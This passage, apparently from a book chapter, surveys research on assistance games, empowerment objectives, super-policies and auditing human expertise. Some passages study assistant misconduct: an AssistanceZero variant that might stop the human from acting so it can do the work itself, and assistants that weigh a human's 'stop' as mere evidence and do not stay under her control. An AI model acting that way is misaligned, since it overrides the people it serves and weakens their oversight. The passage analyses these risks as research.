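Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the office-supply game to work out what an expert gives up by not teaching. If the human considered only her own two items, she would make staples whenever θ, the value of a paperclip, was below one half.

If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. The robot infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and makes 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own items but gained 4.1 on the robot's.

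Making two staples and getting 90 more is worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each item leads to a total of 51 for any θ. A good teacher therefore makes staples when θ is below 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, paperclips when θ is above 51/92. An expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly one half.

The same paper compares the two styles on a grid with several areas of reward. The expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is but little else. The teacher visits both high-reward areas. In tests with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after the teacher's demonstrations. It did best when it assumed the human was moderately competent. A robot that assumes random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that assumes perfect behavior cannot distinguish between the many reward functions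 that make the same path perfect.

All the demonstrators in these tests were programs. The teaching program has access to the reward function and the features the robot uses to describe the grid. It computes what the robot would expect to see under that reward, then searches for a path that resembles this without giving up too much reward.

### When expert action cannot correct the robot

In the office-supply game, a demonstration that teaches badly loses a few points. The outcome is worse in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, where no expert action can get the human what she wants. The game starts with one block on top of another. The human adds a third block and then the robot adds a fourth, and each can put a block at the side or on top. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the L needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong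 one loses 1.

| Where the last two blocks go | Value if she wants the wide shape | Value if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the side | 2 | 0 |
| One at the side, one on top | 0 | 2 |
| Both on top | −2 | 0 |

The robot assumes that she chooses as she would if she were building alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the L, either place is fine, so she picks the side half the time. Let b be the probability that the robot initially gives the wide shape. After it sees a block at the side, its belief becomes

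$$\Pr(\text{wide}\mid\text{side})=\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With b = 0.2, this probability is one third, so the robot still thinks the L is more likely. It puts the last block on top and completes an L. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the L and puts its block at the side, which also completes an L. The probability reaches one half only when b is 1/3. Below that value, someone who wants the wide shape cannot get it, whatever she does.

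A higher β would not help the robot identify the human's goal, because the formula already describes a human who never errs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an "inference ceiling". It arises because the best action for one goal is also among the best actions for the other, so the robot can't be sure which goal the human has, even when the human acts flawlessly.

Their remedy is for the robot to expect the human to choose with its reaction in mind. To work out what such a human would do, they start with the robot above and assume that it sometimes errs. With b = 0.2 and a robot reliability of 1, her expected payoffs are:

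| | She puts her block at the side | She puts her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants the L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She therefore puts her block at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the L. A robot that expects this can infer her goal from that one block and complete the right shape every time. Signaling this way takes no extra work, since someone who wants an L can start in either place. The paper proves that, for games with this property, the resulting pair of strategies is optimal and a computer can find the pair about as quickly as it could plan for a known goal.

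The remedy depends on the human acting as it requires. We can also use the payoffs to work out what happens if she builds naturally. The next table gives the averages when she wants the wide shape 20 percent of the time.

| | She builds naturally | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| The robot expects natural building | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The robot expects teaching | 1.2 | 2 |

A natural builder who wants the wide shape now gets it, which was impossible before. But one who wants the L puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot takes this as a request for the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts of this kind, but reply that even if the robot's model of her is wrong, the robot responds more to what she does and gives her more control. In this game the robot does give her a way to get either shape, but she does worse on average unless she learns to use it.

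### Whether a person with tacit skill could teach

To teach in the block game, the builder has to realize that a block at the side, which would work if she were building alone, could mislead the robot. She could be an excellent builder without this knowledge of the robot and the other shapes it is considering. She might still pick it up as a habit, and after a few wrong shapes start putting her block on top when she wants an L, without being able to say why. Neither paper tests this, because in both papers a program calculates the human's strategy.

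Signaling is harder in the kitchen. The cook can signal without making the result worse only if she has at least two equally good ways to proceed, and a sauce may have only one right moment. She also has to know which explanations of her behavior the robot might confuse. Suppose she judges the sauce by how it coats the spoon, while the robot thinks she may be counting minutes. A good demonstration would change the heat, so that the sauce took a different time to be ready but looked the same when it was. To plan this, she would have to know that she judges by the look of the sauce, and a person with tacit skill may not know that.

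Someone else could plan the cook's demonstration, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Cakmak and Lopes in which a teacher chooses only the starting situations and an expert does the task as usual from each one. A researcher, or perhaps the robot, could set the burner to different heats, and the cook could just make the sauce, without having to explain or exaggerate her skill.

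### Human models built from data and planning

A one-step signal also requires a different action for every possible goal, so it cannot work when there are more goals than actions. In the building task of *AssistanceZero*, a human and an assistant construct a house in a version of Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The task has more than 20,000 possible actions but over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees the blueprint. An action receives a reward of 1 if it brings the structure closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it further away.

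The assistant needs a model of how people build. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of them, and compared eight models. Two learned by trial and error to build as well as possible. Three copied the recorded behavior. The last three combined both approaches using a method called piKL, which searches for useful moves but favors those that people tend to make. The table shows the best of the copying and combined models, trained on all the sessions.

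| Model of the human | Error in predicting people who build alone (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on reward alone | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, trained on reward alone | 6.85 | 100% |
| Copied behavior | 1.89 | 41% |
| Copied behavior plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The models trained on reward alone build faster than people and in a different way. The copying model predicts individual moves best but builds more slowly than people, probably because small errors add up. Combining it with search brings its speed close to people's and makes its predictions only slightly worse. Both the copying and combined models can use the history of play, which may let one model represent people of different skill levels. Both models avoid the ambiguity between reward and competence because the researchers chose the blueprints and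 so knew what each person was trying to build.

The assistant uses a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next moves, and plans ahead with those predictions. Two other assistants were also paired with the piKL human for comparison. One predicts what the human will do next and acts when it is confident, like an autocomplete tool. The other starts from that model and learns to imitate the experienced player.

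| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with human participants, each person built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human assistant's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself.

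People can therefore correct this assistant through ordinary building, with no special code. But they had the blueprint in front of them, and the assistant could place every block as well as they could, so it needed them only for what they knew about the goal. This did not test how the assistant would work with an expert whose timing it could not match.

The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, to give it a clearer training signal. They discarded this variant, and they warn that it could be dangerous because the assistant might prevent the human from acting in order to do the work itself.

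### Assistance that leaves the goal open

An assistant could instead avoid guessing the goal and try to increase the person's influence over what happens. Researchers measure such influence by "empowerment", which in its original form is the largest amount of information that a sequence of actions can carry about the resulting state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} I(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s_T\mid s)$$

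In a world without chance, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach in T steps. A cook who can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. If the robot blocks half of them, her empowerment falls to 2 bits.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the human's empowerment to an assistant's reward. In one of their examples, heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway. A robot could carry her to the far end or move the objects and let her walk, and their method favors moving the objects. It also doesn't open doors at random, because a door that is too small for her or leads to a place she can already reach adds nothing to her empowerment.

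They tested the method in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and only the assistant can move them. The results for a person trapped in the center were:

| Assistant | Reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every position on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
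| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference fails when the assistant drops a block on the true goal. The person then waits beside it, which gives the assistant no more evidence, so both remain stuck. The empowerment assistant moves the block, but it takes nearly twice as long as an assistant with a short and correct list of goals. Du and colleagues also had people steer a simulated lunar lander with an assistant that used a simpler measure, based on how widely the possible final states are spread. This measure led the assistant to steady the craft, and more people landed successfully.

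### Influence as she actually uses it

This first definition counts everything a person could do, including things she never would. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces it with "effective empowerment", which depends on how the human and the assistant really behave:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here s⁺ is the state at a random later time, and I measures how much information her current action gives about s⁺. If the cook adds salt half the time and the soup ends up salted only when she does, her action gives 1 bit. If the robot salts the soup whenever she doesn't, her action gives none.

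The paper proves a link to reward. If J is the average reward of a Boltzmann-rational human over all the goals she might have, then for γ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

so high effective empowerment guarantees at least some reward. One assumption is that, given enough time, the two can reach every state. A stronger one is that her possible reward functions are spread uniformly, with no state more likely to matter than any other. Real cooks care a great deal about dinner and very little about most arrangements of the cutlery, so the guarantee for the average goal may not help with theirs. And although the assistant doesn't need to learn her reward, the proof still assumes that she has one and is noisily rational about it.

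Effective empowerment is an imperfect measure of skill, because an action can carry no more information than its unpredictability allows. If the state includes everything relevant and a cook always does the right thing in a given state, her effective empowerment is zero, however much depends on her. If she relies on a cue that the state leaves out, her choice of which of five minutes to act in can carry up to 2.3 bits. A beginner who picks a minute at random can score the same. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes effective empowerment as a proxy for an agent's capability, but the argument that more influence means more expected reward again depends on rewards being uniformly distributed.

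In experiments, the method did well with simulated people. On grids with more than two obstacles, it outperformed the method of Du and colleagues, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also used the cooking game Overcooked, where the "human" was a program trained to copy recorded players. The scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Infers the reward | AvE | Random |
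|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one episode, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. The paper presents this as following the human's lead. It could also be a mistake, since filling the second pot might have finished a soup sooner.

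### Coding assistants that stop at a decision

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to language models that suggest code. Such assistants often complete too much, and the programmer then has to repair the part where the model guessed wrong. The researchers train the model on the longest stretch of existing code that a language model finds sufficiently predictable:

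$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\ -\log_2\hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{code so far})<\eta\,\}$$

A token is a word or part of a word. With η = 0.32, a stretch of tokens must have a combined probability above 80 percent. If the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.40, the combined probability is 85 percent for the first four and 34 percent for all five. The training example therefore ends after the fourth token, and the programmer writes the fifth. No one has to label examples or say what the program is for.

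With a language model playing the programmer, this training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 percent over ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers then asked 18 people to compare the trained model with a model that lacked this training and whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. The researchers used η = 4 for this comparison, which allows stretches with a probability as low as about 6 percent.

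| | Empowerment | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Participants also found its suggestions more relevant 61 percent of the time, but there were so few of them that this could be due to chance. All the tasks were competition-style problems, and Ellis and colleagues note that everyday code may need a better estimate of what is predictable.

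This assistant leaves the next piece of code to the programmer when it is hard to predict. Many important decisions are hard to predict, but so is the choice of a variable name. An expert's most valuable habit may also be quite predictable, such as always checking for an empty list. The assistant would then write that code for her, which does no harm as long as it predicts correctly. The method gives her room to use skill she could never explain, but it can't be used to identify which of her choices need that skill.

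### When more influence does harm

Maximizing someone's options can conflict with what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, which will leave them far fewer choices of vacation. An assistant should not try to stop them. Empowerment also doesn't account for competence. The toddler in the self-driving car would have more influence over the trip with an off switch in reach, so an assistant designed only to maximize the child's empowerment would have a reason to provide one.

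Helping one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in randomly generated grids and trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the grids, depending on the conditions. They prove that this must happen if the assistant chooses actions that favor the user over the bystander often enough for the bystander's losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate of disempowerment varied greatly with the assistant's objective on the same grids.

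*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective for many people, based on a fair combination of their power over time. It contrasts this with assistance games because the AI doesn't have to learn anyone's actual goals. The AI does need a model of how people would behave for each goal they might have. This model is the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward pair, so designers who don't infer rewards still have to make assumptions about how skillfully people pursue them.

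## Treating the human's intended action as evidence

If an assistant can see what the human is about to do, it can treat her intended action as evidence and then choose the action itself. This gives it an alternative to acting on its own judgment alone or leaving the action to the human. For example, when the cook reaches for the pan, the robot can combine that fact with its thermometer reading before deciding whether the pan should come off the heat.

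The File Deletion Game shows what this can add. When asked, the human refuses on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0, whichever kind of code the assistant has. An assistant that could see her answer in advance would learn her version number from it, and its best plan would be:

| | She would refuse (version 1.0) | She would allow (version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy code | Run it: +3 | Don't run it: 0 |
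| Modern code | Don't run it: 0 | Run it: +5 |

The pair earns 2 on average, the maximum possible in the game, compared with 1.75 for the best plan when the assistant can't see her answer in advance. With modern code the assistant does what she intends, and with legacy code it does the opposite. Her intention works like one of two possible messages, though she doesn't have to know she is sending one.

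### Why the extra evidence cannot hurt

Let S be what the assistant observes, A′ the action the human intends, and R(a) the reward that action a would bring. A policy that uses both S and A′ names an action for every combination of the two. One such policy always names A′, which amounts to letting her act. Others ignore A′, and these include the best policy the assistant could follow alone. The best policy overall must be at least as good as any of them:

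$$E\big[\max_a E[R(a)\mid S,A']\big]\;\ge\;\max\Big\{E\big[\max_a E[R(a)\mid S]\big],\;E[R(A')]\Big\}$$

The comparison with acting alone is Good's theorem, with her intention as the free observation. We can see both comparisons in the off-switch example, where an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| How often the human is wrong | Assistant acts alone | Assistant obeys her | Assistant uses her verdict as evidence |
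|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 45% | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | −3 | 5 |

The assistant follows her in the first row, ignores her in the second, and does the reverse of what she says in the third. A person who is wrong 90 percent of the time is as useful here as one who is right 90 percent of the time.

The guarantee holds only if the assistant knows how the human's intentions relate to the outcomes and she forms the same intentions whether or not the assistant might overrule her. It also covers only reward. The assistant weighs "stop" as evidence rather than obeying it as an instruction, so the argument gives the assistant a reason to pay attention to her but not to leave her in control.

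### The greedy casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a case where people choose badly when they follow their inclinations, even though those inclinations are good evidence. A casino with two slot machines has noticed that sober players prefer machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they are blinking, while drunk players prefer the reverse. The players don't know about this pattern. The casino uses sensors to detect who is drunk and sets the chance of winning accordingly. All four combinations of drunkenness and lights are equally likely, and an asterisk marks the machine the player is inclined to choose in each.

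| | Sober, lights off | Sober, blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

Players who follow their inclinations win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20)/4 = 15 percent of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 percent, which inspectors test by assigning players to machines at random. Each machine pays out 30 percent of the time in this test, so the casino passes. Standard bandit algorithms do no better than choosing machines at random, because neither machine is better on average.

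Suppose an adviser stops each player just before the pull. A player who is about to use machine 1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with them blinking. Machine 1 would pay this player (10 + 20)/2 = 15 percent of the time, and machine 2 would pay (50 + 40)/2 = 45 percent of the time. The odds are reversed for a player who is about to use machine 2. Going against the inclination therefore wins 45 percent of the time, which is as well as an adviser could do by seeing both the lights and the player's blood alcohol. The adviser can tell from the inclination which machine the casino has rigged against the player, though not whether the player is drunk.

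Bareinboim and colleagues call the adviser's rule the regret decision criterion. For a player with inclination x, it picks the action a with the highest value of

$$E[\,Y_{a}\mid X=x\,]$$

where Y_a is the result the player would get from a, and X is the machine the player was about to choose. When a and x are the same, watching the casino floor is enough to estimate this value. When they differ, observation can't help, because nobody on the floor goes against their own inclination. The adviser has to interrupt players, record what each was about to do, and try both machines within each group.

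In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard algorithm had an average regret of 150. One that treated the player's inclination as an additional input had a regret of 11, and a third that also used the record of ordinary play had a regret of about 1. Under a second set of payout rates, players who choose machine 1 win more often than those who choose machine 2 (40 percent against 15), but in a randomized trial machine 2 wins more often (37.5 percent against 35). Players inclined toward either machine would do better on the other, so neither result is enough to choose a machine for a given player.

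Like the win-stay-lose-shift learner, these players are more useful as a source of information than as decision-makers, and the casino designed its machines to have this effect. With a competent person, the assistant's best policy would usually be to follow the person's inclination, departing from it only when the assistant's own information pointed strongly the other way.

### Super-policies

*Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2026) defines a "super-policy" as the best policy that takes an intended action as an input. Either the human or the machine can use one, so a human trader could also treat an algorithm's recommendation as evidence. The paper's clearest example of a machine using a person's intended action is deep brain stimulation, a treatment for conditions such as Parkinson's disease. A patient decides when to switch on the stimulation based on how she feels,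 which no sensor records. The device can measure her brain's electrical activity, which she can't. Her choice may not be the best one, but the device can use it as evidence of how she feels.

Their toy example has a visible condition S and a hidden condition U, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table gives the reward for action 1, and the reward for action 0 is its negative.

| | U = 0 | U = 1 |
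|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | +0.24 | −0.56 |
| S = 1 | −0.96 | +2.24 |

The machine sees only S. Its best policy alone is to choose action 0 when S is 0 and action 1 when S is 1, which earns 0.4 on average. The human's choice depends only on U. She picks action 1 when U is 1 and action 0 when U is 0, except that with probability ε she does the opposite. If ε is zero, she earns 0.6 alone, and the super-policy earns 1 by following her when S is 1 and reversing her choice when S is 0. The formulas in the paper give the averages for other values of ε:

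| ε | Human alone | Machine alone | Super-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The advantage is gone by the time ε reaches 0.3. Her action still matches the hidden condition 70 percent of the time, but it is no longer strong enough evidence to change what the machine would do without it. Conversely, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that two pieces of evidence can be worth more together than separately, because only the combination is strong enough to change the decision.

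For two actions, Wang and colleagues state exactly when the super-policy is strictly better. It beats the machine alone if, in some visible situation, the best action depends on which one the human intends. It beats the human alone if, in some visible situation, one of her intended actions is worse on average than the alternative. When both conditions hold, it beats both. (Their lemma for this last case requires a single situation in which she is wrong whichever action she picks. That is sufficient but not necessary, since the machine might gain by following her in one situation and by ignoring her in another.)

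### Learning a super-policy from old records

The adviser in the casino could experiment on players, but a hospital usually has only records of what doctors did and what happened next. These records don't show how patients would have fared under the treatment their doctor decided against. Simply comparing treated and untreated patients would also mislead, because the doctors based their choices partly on things they didn't write down.

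Wang and colleagues get around this with two extra measurements, called proxies, related to the hidden condition. For the brain-stimulation patient, they suggest a pre-treatment anxiety questionnaire as the "reward proxy" W and her medical history as the "action proxy" Z. They use these proxies to construct a "bridge function", which assigns a number to each value of W so that the numbers average to the right reward.

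One of their simulations is simple enough to do by hand. Action 1 is worth +0.25 if the hidden condition U is 1 and −0.25 if it is 0. The proxy W is a noisy copy of U that is right 60 percent of the time. The bridge function for action 1 assigns +1.25 to W = 1 and −1.25 to W = 0. When U is 1, its average is

$$0.6\times 1.25-0.4\times 1.25=0.25$$

and when U is 0 its average is −0.25, as required. To estimate what action 1 would have earned among people who intended action 0, the machine averages these numbers over that group. It can find the two numbers without ever seeing U. Among the records where the human took action 1, it compares those with Z = 0 and those with Z = 1. Each group gives one equation, and two equations determine two numbers.

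The method rests on several assumptions:

- The human's action does not affect W, and Z has no effect of its own on the reward.
- The visible and hidden conditions include everything that influences both her choice and the reward.
- Every action has some chance of occurring in every visible situation.
- The proxies vary enough with the hidden condition to determine the bridge function.

The third assumption fits poorly with expertise, because a doctor who always treats a certain kind of patient the same way leaves no record of how such patients respond to the alternative treatment.

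### How much it helped

In that simulation, Wang and colleagues gave the algorithm 5,000 records and varied how often the human chose the wrong action. The table shows the average regret for policies that use different inputs, and the lowest regret a super-policy could reach if all the probabilities were known.

| Human is wrong | S only | S and Z | S, Z and her action | Lowest possible with all three |
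|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Seeing her action helped whenever it was informative, but in the last row the algorithm captured well under half of the possible gain. One possible reason is that she took the right action only one time in ten in that row, and the researchers' bound on the regret grows when the human seldom takes the actions that the super-policy would choose. The bridge function also magnifies the noise in the proxy, turning a reward of 0.25 into numbers five times as large. The inequality at the start of this section holds for the ideal super-policy, but one learned from limited data could therefore do worse than the human or the machine alone.

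Over a series of decisions, the super-policy uses its own past actions and all of the human's proposals so far. In simulations with 20 decisions, it reduced regret from 5.68 to 3.54.

The researchers also used records of 13,011 patients whom British hospitals assessed for intensive care in 2010 and 2011. Doctors recommended admission for 4,934 of them. The super-policy used each doctor's recommendation, the patient's age, sex, organ-failure score and early-warning score, and the number of free beds. Its estimated seven-day survival rate was 88.7 percent, compared with 88.2 and 88.1 percent for two policies that didn't use the recommendation. The gain is only about half a percentage point, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.3 points. No patient received care under any of these policies. All three figures are estimates from a bridge function and depend on the assumptions above.

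The super-policy had no advantage on a second set of intensive-care records, from the American MIMIC-III database. The researchers could predict the clinicians' actions from the recorded variables with more than 99 percent accuracy, so the actions added almost no information beyond those variables.

### Testing whether people know something extra

An intended action is useful only if it carries information the machine doesn't already have. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that works even if nobody can say what the information is. They look for pairs of cases with identical machine inputs, then swap the human's judgments within each pair. If the judgments reflect nothing beyond those inputs, swapping should make them worse about as often as it makes them better.

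They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whom to hospitalize, and a standard score estimates each patient's risk from nine recorded features. The doctors hospitalized 86 percent of the patients, and 55 percent of their decisions were right. Hospitalizing everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time, but it would have missed 2 percent of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 1 percent.

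The doctors could tell apart patients whom no algorithm limited to the nine features could distinguish, although a hospital might conclude from these figures that the doctors add little. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the doctors' decisions changed the number of errors in 44. It increased errors in 42 of those pairs and reduced them in only 2, when chance would give about 22 of each. The doctors might have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

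The test shows that extra information exists, but not how useful it is or whether a longer medical record would supply it. It also assumes that the decisions don't affect the outcomes. This is only roughly true here because one of the bad outcomes was returning to the hospital after being sent home. Alur and colleagues note that a different specialist decides on urgent treatment after admission, which reduces the problem.

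### Information the machine has but does not use

A person can also add information by making better use of what the algorithm sees too. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), radiologists and eight leading algorithms looked for collapsed lungs in the same 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. The researchers then looked for groups of patients whom the algorithms could not tell apart. In one group of 148 patients, nearly 30 percent of the total, all eight algorithms diagnosed every patient with a collapsed lung.

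The reported percentages imply that 106 of these patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly ruled it out in 18 of the 42 but also wrongly ruled it out in 17 of the 106. Always following that radiologist would give 107 correct diagnoses, only one more than the algorithms. The radiologist's opinion is still useful as evidence, because it lowers the chance of a collapsed lung from 72 percent to 49 percent when the radiologist sees none and raises it to 79 percent otherwise.

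Alur and colleagues turn this into a general method. Within each group that looks the same to the algorithms, they fit a formula that predicts the outcome Y from the expert's judgment Ŷ. They prove that its average squared error is lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least

$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2-2\alpha$$

where the covariance measures how closely the judgment tracks the outcome within the group, and α measures how much the algorithms can still distinguish there. If the judgment is unrelated to the outcome, the formula gives it no weight.

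The radiologists had only the X-rays, so any information they added came from the image, and a better algorithm might find it too. The emergency doctors knew facts that weren't in the algorithm's nine features, so no algorithm could have extracted them from those features. Better training could therefore remove an assistant's need to consult a person in the first case, but in the second it would need a new sensor or would have to ask the patient.

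### Who should combine the evidence

If a human and an assistant each have useful information, either could in principle combine the two. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well people do this. The measure is how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from seeing someone's judgments, as a share of what it could gain from all the available information. In a study where people tried to spot faked videos, their judgments alone contained about 15 percent of the available value, and an algorithm's predictions contained about 65 percent. When people saw the predictions before giving their final answers, those answers contained about 30 percent, which means that much of the information in the algorithm's predictions was lost when people had the final say.

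The human and the AI may still hold different information. For chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that combining radiologists' written reports with any one of five models gave better predictions than either alone. Byun and Wilder (2026) argue in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that the relationship between the human's errors and the AI's matters most. If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the human, a decision-maker can find strategies guaranteed to improve the result.

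These findings favor an assistant that uses the human's judgment as an input over one that gives advice and leaves the decision to her. But the faked-video task had a known right answer and plenty of past cases from which to learn how much weight to give each judgment. Without such a record, an assistant would have to guess the weights.

### Preferences that written criteria do not predict

In these medical and video tasks, researchers could check a judgment against a fact. Whether a story is gripping or a proof is elegant is a matter of preference, and people often can't say what their preference is based on. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of such preferences can be predicted from written criteria.

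They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields, and divided them into 42 prediction tasks. The judgments are decisions that people had already made for their own purposes. Some are verdicts by gatekeepers, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Others are selections by experts, such as prizes, or votes by a community, such as upvotes on a joke. For each task, the researchers compared three kinds of model:

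- One uses only computer programs that check a text, for instance by running its code.
- One adds criteria written in ordinary language, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which a language model scores.
- The full model is a language model trained directly on the texts and people's decisions, with the criteria scores as additional input.

The measure is the probability that a model ranks a preferred text above one that people passed over, so guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria captured 0.165/0.292, or 57 percent, of the full model's improvement over guessing. Spangher and colleagues call the rest the articulability gap. The next table gives their summary range for each field and the gaps for some individual tasks, some of which fall outside that range.

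| Field | Share that written criteria capture | Gaps in particular tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | At least 85% | 8–26% |
| Software | At least 85% | 8–28% |
| Law and journalism | At least 85% | |
| Humor | 61–85% | About 15% for upvotes on jokes |
| Creative writing | 61–85% | None for best-of lists, 43% for upvotes on stories |
| Academic peer review | 61–85% | 36% for prizes, 39% for acceptance, 42% for citations |

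Surprisingly, written criteria such as misdirection predicted the popularity of jokes well, although programs could check only about a third of what those criteria captured. Across fields, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgment (a correlation of 0.46).

A gap like this could just mean that the researchers had missed some criteria. They estimated how much the missing criteria would add from how quickly their searches stopped finding new ones. For example, if the last round of searching improved the score by 0.002 and a fifth of its proposals were new, all further rounds should add about 0.002 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0005. For the short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated limit of 0.668. Better wording, stronger language models as judges and other ways of combining the scores did not close the gap either. The researchers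 also looked for cues that predict success without reflecting quality, such as the time of day a post went up, and corrected for them.

The gap affects which texts a model selects. When the full model and the criteria picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, it was right 1.4 times as often.

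### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

Spangher and colleagues do not call the gap tacit knowledge, because they have only ruled out other explanations and haven't shown that it matches anything a person knows but cannot say. Automated methods found or refined all the criteria, and no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. The scores also depend on what a language model can recognize. When two people read texts with large gaps, they could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist at the end or a new idea, though these qualities were hard to describe in more detail. The researchers never asked the people who made the original choices to explain them.

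The researchers measured the gap by comparing a model that learned from people's recorded choices with one that relied on written criteria, so the gap includes only what a machine has already learned without deferring to anyone. A robot might learn a cook's unstated taste in the same way. If it had records of thousands of sauces that she had accepted or sent back, it might predict her verdict on the next one better than it could from any recipe, without waiting for her. The measurement doesn't capture preferences that the model trained on choices failed to learn, because it can't separate them from noise.

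The researchers recommend leaving some judgments to people, but only where learning from choices fails, and they describe this advice as speculative. One of their reasons is that some groups keep changing their standards, so a model would always be learning from old choices. They cite the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, who give the example of writing a genuine love letter.

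### An intention has to come from someone who is paying attention

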